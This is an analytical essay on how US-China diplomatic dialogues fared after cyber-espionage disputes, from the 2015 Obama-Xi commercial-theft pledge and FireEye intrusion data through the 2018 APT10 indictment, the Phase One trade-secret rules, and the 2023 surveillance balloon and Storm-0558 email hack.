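The United States had also delivered its warning privately. National Security Adviser Susan Rice visited Beijing in late August and apparently told the Chinese leadership that failure to curb commercial theft would spoil the summit. Xi agreed to send a special envoy and chose Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member who headed the Communist Party commission in charge of the police, courts and state security.

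Meng was in the United States from 9 to 12 September. Officials from the ministries of public security, state security and justice and from the internet regulator accompanied him, according to The Diplomat (2015). That list did not include the People's Liberation Army, although its officers were the ones under indictment.

Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson brought the delegation together with officials from the State, Treasury and Justice departments, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. FBI Director James Comey and Rice also met Meng, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting*. The Treasury's presence mattered because it would have issued the sanctions.

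The decisive session lasted through the night of Friday, 11 September. An unnamed official told the Washington Post that negotiators had reached "substantial agreement" on several cyber issues. The official said they had enough of a framework for the visit to go ahead, which had clearly been China's goal. The negotiators had not resolved their differences over sanctions but wanted to avoid overshadowing the visit, according to the Reuters account in Fortune (2015). VOA (2015) reported that Washington would announce no sanctions before Xi arrived and possibly none afterwards.

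Beijing's public position began to change on 15 September, when a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would hold accountable anyone who carried out cyber espionage from its territory. Around the same time, Chinese authorities arrested a handful of hackers and claimed they were connected to the OPM breach.

Obama kept up the public pressure even after the sanctions were put on hold. On 16 September he called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" and said he was prepared to take countermeasures, according to Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. Xi replied in a newspaper interview and a speech in Seattle on 22 September that his government did not steal commercial secrets in any form or encourage companies to do so. He could therefore present the coming pledge as existing policy without admitting any past theft.

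### What the two presidents agreed

Obama and Xi issued no joint document on cyber security. Their governments published separate lists of results on 25 and 26 September, but both lists contain the same cyber wording, which negotiators had settled in advance. The evidence for the agreement therefore does not depend on one leader's account of a conversation.

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) both contain the central clause, under which neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The clause covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

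| Part of the clause | Covered | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Either government, and thieves it knowingly supports | Companies or hackers acting without the government's knowledge |
| Method | Theft by computer | Theft without computers, such as an employee carrying out papers |
| What they take | Intellectual property and confidential business information | Personnel records, diplomatic and military secrets |
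| Purpose | Competitive advantage for companies | Intelligence and military use |

The OPM breach would not have violated this clause, since the thieves took personnel records and American officials saw no commercial purpose. Commercial purpose is also the hardest condition to prove, because investigators often cannot find out who received a stolen file. The clause names no particular technology, so whether it covers the theft of AI model weights depends on the same conditions.

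A second passage in the Chinese list is weaker, saying only that countries "should not" conduct or knowingly support the misappropriation of intellectual property for commercial advantage, but it is broader because it is not limited to theft by computer. Glaser and Vitello also mention a promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but neither government's text contains one. In both texts, the governments only welcome a July 2015 report by a UN expert group on norms for cyberspace.

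The agreement also addressed the old dispute over whether Washington supplied evidence of intrusions. Within the limits of their national laws, the two governments agreed to answer requests for help promptly, cooperate in investigating cybercrime and collecting electronic evidence, and report the results. They also agreed to form a group of senior experts on norms.

The agreement does not provide for inspections or penalties. Obama kept the threat of sanctions and asked at the joint press conference whether actions would follow the words. By 16 October, when Rollins and colleagues published their analysis for Congress, the Treasury had not sanctioned anyone under the April order.

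Rollins and colleagues thought that in the clause China appeared to accept, for the first time, the American distinction between commercial theft and spying for national security. They also noted doubts about whether the army shared Xi's intentions. Some Chinese analysts criticised the concession, but only in private. In November, China and the other G20 members issued a similar statement against commercial cyber theft. Critics objected that it said countries "should" refrain and that it had no means of enforcement.

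### The High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime

Diplomats had led the Cyber Working Group, but ministers responsible for police and internal security were to lead the new dialogue. The Chinese Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service, also took part. The agreement called for a first meeting by the end of 2015 and then meetings twice a year.

The dialogue met three times in all and kept to that schedule.

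| Date and place | Chairs | Hotline | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2015, Washington | Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Jeh Johnson; State Councillor Guo Shengkun | Scope and procedures to be worked out | Guidelines for requesting help; joint exercise planned |
| 14 June 2016, Beijing | Homeland Security Under Secretary Suzanne Spaulding; Guo | Work plan settled; test planned before September | Regular exchange of information on threats; second exercise planned |
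| 7 December 2016, Washington | Lynch and Johnson; Guo | In operation | Renewed pledge against commercial theft; yearly meetings proposed |

The first round took place on time despite new friction. Five weeks earlier, a US destroyer sailed within 12 nautical miles of Subi Reef, which China occupies in the South China Sea. On 18 November, the head of US counterintelligence, Bill Evanina, said publicly that he saw "no indication" of a change in Chinese hacking.

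Much of the work was procedural. According to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), the guidelines defined what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should answer. Officials rehearsed their procedures in an exercise in April 2016. The Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) lists cooperation against commercial theft as a priority, alongside crimes that neither government had any interest in defending, namely online child pornography, fraudulent business e-mails, firearms trafficking and terrorist use of technology.

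The OPM breach came up at the first round, but only the Chinese side reported it. The news agency Xinhua wrote that an investigation had found the case to be criminal, not state-sponsored. The US government did not comment on whether that was true. US officials had privately expressed little doubt that China was responsible, so they probably chose not to dispute the Chinese account in public. Each government kept its own account, and the dialogue could move on to other cases.

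The presidents had meant the hotline for problems that arose when one side asked the other for help with an intrusion. Ministers and vice-ministers were among those who could use it, according to Chen's *Consensus reached on cybercrime* (2015). On the day of the summit, emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015) quoted a critic who doubted the hotline's value. It seemed to cover only cybercrime, leaving out incidents that affected national security. The Chinese military had also failed several times to answer an earlier hotline, including after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001.

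The cyber hotline took until the second half of 2016 to set up. The Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) mentions continued use of the hotline but gives no example, so the hotline's value in a real dispute is unknown.

At the third round, a month after Trump's election, the ministers recommended meeting once a year and planned a fourth round for 2017, which never took place under that name. In April 2017 Trump and Xi replaced the dialogue with the Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, one of four new bodies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump's State Visit to China*. The change followed a new president's reorganisation of all the main talks, so it is poor evidence that spying accusations had damaged this dialogue.

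### Did Chinese hacking decline?

The most detailed public evidence comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the American security firm that by then owned Mandiant. The report examined 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 cases between early 2013 and mid-2016 in which these groups broke into a victim's network. Of these, 182 affected organisations in the United States and 80 affected victims in 25 other countries.

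The monthly number of active intrusions began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It dropped further before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the total decline at 90 percent over two years and reported that security executives and government advisers believed China was keeping its pledge.

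Hacking continued, however. FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group entered an American technology company in August 2015 and by the following March was collecting data on navigation software, probably to take the software. In April and May 2016, three groups entered four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them, though FireEye did not see the groups take any data.

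These figures do not directly measure compliance. The agreement prohibits theft for a commercial purpose, while FireEye counted network intrusions regardless of what the intruder took or who received it. As the firm acknowledged, classifying a theft is difficult. Navigation technology, for example, can serve a country's army as well as its companies, so an outsider who cannot see the final user often cannot tell whether the theft was commercial. Some of the decline could therefore have been in intrusions that the agreement allowed, and those that continued might not have violated it.

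FireEye's data also came from its own clients and monitoring systems. The firm considered the data a reasonable picture of Chinese activity, but its clients were not a random sample of companies. Because FireEye counted only successful intrusions, better defences at those clients would have lowered the number even if Chinese hackers had tried just as often.

US government assessments from the first year were mixed. Evanina had doubts, while the unnamed officials said theft by the army had fallen. In 2016 intelligence officials quietly confirmed the general decline, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. By late 2018, however, US officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the agreement.

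### Competing explanations

The agreement and the decline in hacking need separate explanations because the decline started first.

The threat of sanctions is the best explanation for the agreement. For fifteen months after the indictment, Beijing refused to resume the cyber talks. Within two weeks of the leak about sanctions, it sent a Politburo member to Washington with senior police and intelligence officials. Obama could also offer to withhold the sanctions, whereas he could not easily have offered to drop criminal charges. Xi obtained a visit without new penalties and did not have to admit to past theft.

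The visit was probably as important as the threat of sanctions. It was Xi's first state visit to the United States, and its results included a joint statement on climate change and an order for 300 Boeing aircraft. New sanctions on Chinese companies a few days earlier would have embarrassed him at home and abroad. The White House used the threat and the visit together, so the case does not show whether the threat would have worked without a summit.

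Intrusions began to fall in mid-2014, almost a year before Obama signed the sanctions order, so the threat of sanctions cannot explain why the decline began. The indictment of May 2014 fits that date better. John Carlin, who had overseen the case at the Justice Department, pointed to it when discussing the decline. FireEye also thought Beijing had probably taken the charges more seriously than many Americans expected. But the charges concerned one army unit, while the count of intrusions covered 72 groups, and FireEye found no coordinated change in how the groups worked. Washington also saw no immediate drop in attempted intrusions.

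Changes inside China began at about the same time. Xi took charge of cyber policy in February 2014, and in June the army set up a new centre for cyber intelligence. His anti-corruption campaign also targeted officials and officers who used state resources for their own purposes, which could include hacking for a company on the side. The largest reform, which put the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force, came only on 31 December 2015, too late to have started the decline, but the earlier measures could have contributed to it. They would also have made the September pledge easier for Xi to make, because it prohibited some of the freelance theft he already wanted to stop.

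Stealthier hacking could also explain part of the decline. FireEye described the threat in 2016 as "less voluminous but more focused, calculated". After a report exposed one group's main tool in late 2014, the group developed replacements, some designed to avoid detection. Another group appeared to stop attacking American organisations but continued to use servers in the United States for operations elsewhere. FireEye saw such changes only in individual groups, which counts against stealth as the main cause. But FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so its figures do not measure how much of the decline came from better concealment.

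## Hacking charges during the trade war, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 American officials began to say openly that China was breaking the 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft. By then two dialogues covered the subject, the Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue and the trade negotiations. The first had met once and did not meet again. The trade negotiators suspended talks several times over tariffs but never over a hacking charge, and in January 2020 they produced a signed agreement.

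### One meeting in October 2017

The Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue continued and expanded the 2015 cybercrime talks, according to USITO's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue Held*. Its only known meeting took place in Washington on 4 October 2017. Attorney General Jeff Sessions and Acting Homeland Security Secretary Elaine Duke chaired it for the United States, and Guo Shengkun again chaired for China.

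Cyber security was now one of four topics. The two governments promised to work out within three months how to return people under final deportation orders, with travel documents due 30 days after officials verified a person's identity. They planned to exchange intelligence on fentanyl and other drugs, and to pursue fugitives only in ways that respected each other's sovereignty and laws. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, they also kept the cyber security hotline and reaffirmed the 2015 commitments, which included a pledge against commercial theft and an agreement to maintain a high-level dialogue on cybercrime.

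The ministers set no date for a second round, saying only that they intended to make enough progress "to make possible another Dialogue in 2018". No second round is publicly known to have taken place, and the dialogue lapsed. Its predecessor had met three times in little more than a year.

The public record does not show why the cyber dialogue met only once. Spying disputes may have contributed, but two of the other three dialogues that Trump and Xi created in April 2017, one on economics and one on social and cultural issues, also met only once. Two of the cyber dialogue's three chairs had left their posts by the end of 2017. Another reason is that from 2018 Washington pursued its complaint about hacking through tariffs and trade talks, which left the cyber dialogue with less to do.

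### The Section 301 findings

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate unfair foreign practices and respond with tariffs. On 22 March 2018, USTR published its findings on China after a seven-month investigation. It accused Beijing of pressing foreign companies to hand over technology in return for market access, imposing unfair licensing rules on them, and directing Chinese companies to buy American technology firms. Finally, it found that the Chinese government had carried out and supported intrusions into American commercial networks. Espionage was only one part of the case, and most of the other practices took place openly.

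Trump ordered tariffs the same day, and China prepared its own. Six weeks later Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin led a delegation to Beijing, and in mid-May Vice-Premier Liu He came to Washington. As in 2013, a public accusation of state hacking had preceded a new negotiation, but the threat of tariffs explains China's interest in talking much better. In a white paper, China's State Council Information Office (2025) wrote that Beijing had to take forceful countermeasures but also held many rounds of consultations to stabilise trade relations.

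In September 2018 Trump imposed tariffs on another $200 billion of Chinese goods, and Beijing cancelled a planned round of talks. A Chinese vice-minister of commerce asked how anyone could negotiate with a knife at his neck. The talks recovered on 1 December, when Trump and Xi agreed in Buenos Aires to a 90-day truce.

### The charges against APT10

On 20 December, less than three weeks into the truce, US prosecutors unsealed charges against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. They alleged that the two men belonged to the hacking group APT10, worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the city's bureau of the Ministry of State Security.

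From 2014 on, the group mainly targeted managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. Its members installed malware disguised as ordinary system files on a provider's computers and stole administrators' passwords. They used the passwords to enter the networks of the provider's clients, packed the files they wanted into encrypted archives and moved them through another client's computers before taking them out. The victims were in at least 12 countries. In an earlier campaign, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, the group had stolen hundreds of gigabytes from technology companies and US agencies, including two NASA centers. It also took personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy.

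The counts were conspiracy to break into computers, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft. Unlike in 2014, they did not include economic espionage. None of the three counts requires proof of the commercial purpose on which the 2015 pledge depends, so a jury could have convicted both men without deciding whether Beijing had violated the pledge.

American officials differed in how firmly they made that accusation. In *Joint Statement*, Secretary of State Pompeo and Homeland Security Secretary Nielsen (2018) wrote that the United States "is concerned that this activity violates" Xi's commitments. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein accused Beijing of repeated violations, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018). The South China Morning Post quoted him as saying China "may not intend to live up to its promises".

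Allied governments joined in, which they had not done for earlier indictments of Chinese hackers. Segal (2018), in *Cyber Week in Review*, counted eleven countries that issued statements condemning Chinese cyber espionage, many of which also named APT10. The Australian Government (2018) said in *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* that APT10 had acted on behalf of the Ministry of State Security.

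China's reply was much like its reply in 2014, but the consequences differed. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying called the accusation fabricated, demanded that Washington withdraw the charges and repeated that the government had never supported the theft of commercial secrets. She also accused the United States of large-scale spying and warned Britain that its criticism could damage cooperation, according to China Daily's *China firmly opposes groundless accusations on cybersecurity issue* (2018). But she did not announce that China would suspend any dialogue. The cyber dialogue had not met for fourteen months, so Beijing had little to suspend in that field.

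### The trade talks after the charges

Mnuchin said on the day of the indictment that it would not impede the trade talks. An American delegation arrived in Beijing on schedule on 7 January 2019. The talks lasted two and a half days instead of the planned two, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. agree to maintain close contact after vice-ministerial level talks conclude* (2019).

USTR's *Statement on the United States Trade Delegation's Meetings in Beijing* (2019) lists "cyber intrusions and cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial purposes" among the issues on which the 90-day negotiation was meant to bring structural change in China. The Beijing meetings produced no agreement, and PBS's *No clear path for U.S.-China trade dispute as round of talks ends* reported no sign of progress on cyber theft.

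Liu He then led a Chinese team to Washington for two days of talks at the end of January. The meeting went ahead even though US prosecutors had just charged Huawei with stealing trade secrets from the American phone company T-Mobile. The White House listed cyber theft as one of seven subjects discussed. According to the White House, negotiators discussed cyber theft again in mid-February and agreed to put any commitments into written memoranda. Later that month Trump postponed the tariff increase due on 1 March.

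Washington had taken some care to protect these talks. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported on 11 December that people familiar with the matter had been expecting the indictments for weeks, so they are unlikely to have surprised Beijing. Sanctions were also under discussion, according to Lawfare, but none were imposed. Bloomberg's *Hacking Case Adds to Trump's China Campaign and Trade Deal Risks* cites two people familiar with the deliberations who said that Mnuchin had blocked them. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, heard from several people that Mnuchin feared Beijing's reaction and the effect on trade. The Treasury would not discuss its deliberations but said that the issues were unrelated to trade. The talks survived the accusation, but if Bishop's sources were right, the US government had deliberately kept it mild.

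The arrest of Meng Wanzhou makes it harder to judge how the hacking charges affected the talks in these weeks. Canadian police detained Meng, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, on 1 December at Washington's request. American prosecutors accused her of fraud, not espionage, for deceiving banks about Huawei's business in Iran. Her arrest angered Beijing far more than the APT10 charges did. China detained two Canadians within ten days but continued its talks with the United States. Trump had also linked her case to a possible trade deal, which gave Beijing another reason to keep negotiating. Chinese conduct in January therefore cannot be attributed to the hacking case alone, though it does suggest that the talks could have survived a more serious charge than the one against Zhu and Zhang.

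### What Phase One required

US and Chinese negotiators had held twelve rounds of talks by late August 2019 without resolving the trade dispute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Relations* (2019). The worst break came in May 2019, when Washington accused Beijing of going back on agreed text and raised tariffs. On 15 January 2020, the two governments signed a partial deal known as Phase One.

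The hacking complaint entered the deal as a matter of Chinese commercial law. The U.S. and Chinese governments' *Economic and Trade Agreement* (2020) has seven articles on trade secrets, whose main demands on China were these:

| Subject | What China had to do | Use to a company whose secrets were stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Cover all individuals, groups and companies | It can sue a hacker or former employee as well as a competitor |
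| Prohibited acts | List electronic intrusion and breach of confidentiality | Stealing a secret through a network clearly counts as misappropriation |
| Burden of proof | Shift it to the accused once the owner produces initial evidence | It need not prove exactly how the secret was taken |
| Court orders | Treat use or attempted use of the secret as urgent | A judge can stop the use before the trial ends |
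| Criminal cases | Stop requiring proof of actual losses before an investigation | Police can act before the thief has profited |
| Officials | Punish unauthorised disclosure of secrets submitted to agencies | Regulators are less likely to pass its files to a competitor |

The rule on proof goes furthest. If an owner shows that the accused had an opportunity to obtain the secret and is using materially the same information, the accused must show that it did not misappropriate the secret. This helps victims of hacking, who may recognise their own designs in a competitor's product but have no evidence of the break-in.

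USTR's *Phase One Agreement IP Fact Sheet* says that trade-secret owners could now sue "cyberhackers". That would be of little use against APT10, because an American company would have had to sue people working with Chinese intelligence in a Chinese court. The trade-secret articles also contain no promise that the state itself would refrain from hacking. The 2015 pledge had addressed government conduct, but it gave victims no remedy.

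This made it easier for Beijing to sign. The text describes trade-secret protection as part of improving China's business environment, so the government could present the changes as its own reform without admitting anything. It had already added several of them, including liability for electronic intrusion, to its competition law in April 2019, during the talks. Washington only affirmed that US law offered equivalent protection.

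A separate chapter of the Phase One agreement dealt with the open methods in the Section 301 findings. According to USTR's *Phase One Agreement Technology Transfer Fact Sheet*, the chapter prohibits China from using a range of practices to extract technology from American companies. But Freking and Wiseman (2020), in *Read the full U.S.-China 'Phase 1' trade agreement*, judged that the deal left Washington's fundamental differences with Beijing unresolved.

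### Equifax and the consulates

On 10 February 2020, less than four weeks after the signing, the Justice Department announced charges against four members of the Chinese army over the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. The intruders had taken the names, birth dates and social security numbers of about 145 million Americans. Like the personnel records of 2015, these data are most useful to an intelligence service, but prosecutors also charged the four with economic espionage because the intruders had copied Equifax's database designs. The Chinese Foreign Ministry denied any involvement and again pointed to American spying.

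The trade deal took effect four days later, as scheduled. Washington halved its 15 percent tariff on one group of Chinese goods, a step that Covington's *U.S.-China "Phase One" Trade Deal* (2020) had listed for that day, and China halved some of its own tariffs. This is only a modest test of whether hacking charges disrupt dealings between the two governments, because no negotiating round was due, each side was receiving benefits it had already negotiated, and the coronavirus outbreak occupied most of Beijing's attention.

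The dispute of July 2020 was much sharper. On 21 July the Justice Department charged two more hackers. Demers said in *Assistant Attorney General John C. Demers Remarks for Press Conference* that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security. On the same day, Washington ordered China to close its consulate in Houston within 72 hours, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called it a center of spying and intellectual property theft. Beijing denied this and ordered the United States to close its consulate in Chengdu, which shut on 27 July.

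Senior trade officials were due to review the Phase One deal in mid-August, but Trump said he had postponed the talks because of China's handling of the coronavirus. On 24 August, four weeks after the Chengdu consulate closed, Liu He spoke by telephone with Mnuchin and Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer, and both governments reported progress. The dispute over the consulates may have added to the ill feeling, but the review was delayed by little more than a week.

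### Why the trade talks survived

Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, expected Beijing to disregard the APT10 case. He told Bloomberg that such charges "put no economic or political pressure on China at all" and compared them to the indictment of 2014. But Beijing did react to that indictment, and Washington lost the Cyber Working Group as a result. The APT10 defendants, Zhu and Zhang, were obscure employees of a small company, but their low standing cannot be the main reason the trade talks survived. The talks also outlasted the disputes over Equifax, where the defendants were soldiers like those of 2014, and over a consulate, which is an organ of the state.

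Scissors had a stronger case about economic pressure. None of the hacking charges came with sanctions on the state-owned companies that might have gained from the thefts. The closest example is Huawei. Washington restricted its purchases from American suppliers in May 2019, but the talks had broken down over tariffs a few days earlier, so the restrictions cannot be blamed for the lack of talks in the following weeks.

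A fuller explanation is that China tended to retaliate in the same field as the grievance. It suspended cyber talks over hacking charges in 2014, cancelled trade talks over tariffs in 2018 and closed a US consulate in 2020 after the United States closed a Chinese one. The division of work in Beijing made this easier. The Foreign Ministry had run the Chinese side of the Cyber Working Group and could halt it alone. The trade talks were run by Liu He, who outranked the ministry's spokesmen and diplomats. In December 2018, Bonnie Glaser of the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubted that the two governments could keep such issues separate for long, but they did so for the next twenty months.

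Both governments had good reason to keep the trade talks going. Falling financial markets had made Trump eager for a deal, and China faced higher tariffs if the truce ran out. Neither government had a comparable deadline in the cyber dialogue, where a missed meeting had no consequences that voters or exporters would notice. Mutual need best explains why the trade talks survived, and it also explains Mnuchin's reported veto of sanctions. The talks still broke off in September 2018 and May 2019, both times over tariffs, which the two sides were negotiating.

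## The surveillance balloon and the email hack of 2023

By early 2023, few regular US–China talks remained for a spying dispute to damage. China had cut most of its diplomatic links with Washington after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali and agreed that Secretary of State Antony Blinken would go to Beijing to follow up on their discussions.

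In February 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon over the United States led Washington to postpone Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. In July Microsoft disclosed that a China-based group had broken into email accounts at government agencies, and the Washington Post reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was among the victims. She still went to Beijing in August, and the two governments set up new official contacts.

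### The balloon and the postponed visit

On Wednesday, 1 February, a large white balloon floated over Billings, Montana, where people could photograph it from the ground. The next day the Pentagon said it had "very high confidence" that the balloon was Chinese and was collecting information from sensitive sites. Montana has about 150 silos for intercontinental missiles.

Beijing acknowledged on Friday that the balloon was Chinese but said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that winds had blown off course. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said it regretted the entry into American airspace and would keep talking to Washington about it, according to Michigan Public's *Blinken postpones his Beijing trip after a Chinese balloon is spotted* (2023). This response was much milder than China's replies to the indictments of 2014 and 2018. A Pentagon spokesman rejected the explanation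 the same day and said the balloon carried surveillance equipment.

Blinken was due to leave that Friday for meetings on 5 and 6 February, but he telephoned Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat, to postpone the trip. He then told reporters that the balloon clearly violated US sovereignty and international law. He said his staff had consulted other agencies and Congress before concluding that conditions were not right for a constructive visit, and that he would go when they were. Semafor's *Blinken cancels visit to China* quotes a State Department official who gave a more practical reason, that the balloon would have "significantly narrowed the agenda". The US military shot the balloon down on Saturday, once it was over the ocean.

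In 2014 China, the accused government, had walked out of the talks. This time the United States withdrew, even though it was the accuser and China had expressed regret and had not asked for a delay. Domestic pressure is a likely influence on the US decision. House Speaker Kevin McCarthy and other Republicans were demanding action, and Blinken would have been shaking hands in Beijing within days of a Chinese balloon crossing the United States. Tensions over other matters do not explain the decision. Washington had announced that week that its forces would gain access to more bases in the Philippines, but that was a Chinese grievance, and Beijing still wanted the visit to go ahead.

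Blinken reached Beijing on 18 June, nineteen weeks later than planned. In the meantime, CIA Director William Burns and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had both met senior Chinese officials, according to Axios' *Blinken will make long-delayed China trip this week* (2023). Sullivan met Wang in Vienna in May.

The balloon was probably not the only cause of the delay. Later in February, Blinken told NPR that he would reschedule once China showed that it wanted "to engage in a responsible manner", according to HuffPost's *Antony Blinken Explains Why He Canceled Trip To China*. But in April Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met McCarthy in the United States, and China responded with military exercises around the island, which would have made a visit that month difficult even without the balloon.

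The postponement delayed the talks more than it reduced what they were likely to achieve. Officials had expected no major breakthrough in February, and they again played down the prospects before the June visit, according to CBS News' *U.S. Secretary of State Antony Blinken to go to China*.

### How the hackers read official email

While the two governments prepared the June visit, hackers were reading the email of the American officials involved. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

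After a user logs in, an online email service recognises them by a token, a piece of data that the provider signs with a secret cryptographic key. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021. With it they could forge tokens and open a mailbox without its owner's password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software meant that the email service for companies and government agencies accepted the forged tokens too. The hackers could therefore have entered almost any account on that service. Microsoft never established how or when they got the key.

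The hackers used this access selectively. The Board counted 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals among the victims. At least 391 of the compromised personal accounts were in the United States. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone and could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Besides Raimondo, the victims included Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador in Beijing, and Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia.

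The Board judged that the group was affiliated with the Chinese state and was gathering intelligence. It thought Blinken's upcoming trip may have been part of the motive. If so, the return to high-level diplomacy gave Chinese intelligence a reason to spy. But the hackers reached only unclassified systems, which American officials generally assume others may read.

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June because it had paid for a detailed log of mailbox access and written its own rules to flag unusual activity. It alerted Microsoft on 16 June, the day Blinken left for Beijing. By 19 June, while he was still there, its investigators knew that someone had opened six of the department's accounts, some belonging to staff supporting the trip. CNN (2023) reported that the investigators did not yet know China was responsible and that few people in the department had heard about the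 intrusion.

Blinken's June visit is therefore no evidence of how a public accusation affects a dialogue. Raimondo's visit is a better test because the hack had been in the news for weeks by then.

### From the disclosure to Raimondo's visit

Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on 24 June and disclosed the hack on 11 July, blaming a China-based group. The US government was more careful in an advisory that the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on 12 July. Citing Microsoft, the agencies attributed the intrusion only to "advanced persistent threat" actors, a technical term for skilled and patient hackers. The passage, quoted in The Hacker News' *China-Backed Cyber Attack* (2023), does not mention China.

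Beijing responded as though Washington had accused it. Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin called the allegation "disinformation" and the United States "the world's largest hacker empire", according to Fortune's *China government hackers worked for months to infiltrate Microsoft accounts* (2023). He did not threaten to call off any talks.

On 13 July Blinken met Wang Yi in Jakarta for longer than expected. A senior American official said Blinken had raised the breach and warned that Washington would hold those responsible to account, but the official would not say that he had directly accused China, according to Dawn's *US takes up hacking with China as issue threatens ties*. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, however, said the State Department would not confirm that he had mentioned this particular hack.

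Raimondo was still planning her trip. On 21 July she confirmed a "very significant" hack at her department but did not confirm that the hackers had read her own email, according to The Washington Times (2023). Her department announced the visit on 22 August. Around the same time, it took 27 Chinese companies off a list that limited their access to American technology, which The Washington Times described as a goodwill gesture.

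She was in China from 27 to 30 August. On 28 August she and Commerce Minister Wang Wentao agreed on four forms of contact, which the Commerce Department's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister of Commerce* sets out:

| Contact | Purpose | Level and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial issues working group | Solving trade and investment problems, with company representatives present | Vice-ministers, twice a year from early 2024 |
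| Export control enforcement information exchange | Explaining how Washington enforces its export controls | Assistant secretary, first meeting on 29 August |
| Expert talks on trade secrets | Protecting secrets that companies submit when they apply for licences | Technical specialists, no date given |
| Ministers' meetings | Commercial and economic issues | Raimondo and Wang, at least once a year |

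The export-control exchange met in Beijing the next day. Regular contact between the two governments on this subject was new, but the exchange had a narrow purpose. According to Fortune (2023), Raimondo said the meetings would provide information and would not change the controls. On the same trip, she rejected a Chinese appeal to relax them. McDonald (2023), in *Top Biden official visits China to reboot trade ties*, found neither side ready to make concessions.

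The talks on trade secrets covered leaks from Chinese licensing offices, a problem the Phase One deal had already addressed. They did not deal with hacking, so none of the new bodies had the email hack on its agenda.

### What Raimondo told her hosts

Raimondo raised the hack in China, telling reporters on 30 August that she had mentioned it "as an example of an action that erodes trust", according to AFP's *US's Raimondo says raised alleged hacking of her email with Chinese officials* (2023). Back in the United States, she told NBC more bluntly, "They did hack me."

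Two accounts of the Chinese reply differ, although both draw on the same CNN interview of 3 September. Fox Business' *Biden official says she confronted China over email hack in high-level visit* says the officials denied knowing about the hack. The Daily Beast's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Slammed Chinese Officials Over Hacking to Their Faces* says they first denied knowing about it and later claimed it was unintentional. That claim would have been close to an admission, and no Chinese official is known to have repeated it in public.

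The agreements went ahead despite Raimondo's complaint, and she continued to complain afterward. *Gina Raimondo warns China* (Diaz, 2023) reports that she spoke on CBS of "a great deal of progress" but said there could be "no trust" until Beijing acted on matters such as more predictable regulation.

### Why the outcomes differed

The balloon did more harm to diplomacy than the email hack, and the amount of intelligence that China gained cannot explain the difference. NPR's national security correspondent doubted that the balloon could collect much more than satellites already did, while the hackers read the messages of people who made American policy on China.

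| | Balloon | Email hack |
|---|---|---|
| Time from disclosure to the planned trip | One day | Nearly seven weeks |
| The operation at the time of disclosure | Still under way | Stopped more than two weeks earlier |
| Who publicly blamed China first | The Pentagon | Microsoft |
| China's first response | Regret and an explanation | Denial and a countercharge |

Visibility explains more of the difference between the two cases, since television could show the balloon but not the forged login token used in the email hack. The Wilson Center pointed out that Chinese balloons had crossed American airspace at least three times during Trump's first term, but the public did not see them and no diplomatic incident followed. This comparison is useful because the kind of spying was the same and only the publicity differed. It does not show whether seeing the balloon mattered more than hearing officials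 blame China for it, since the public did neither in the earlier cases.

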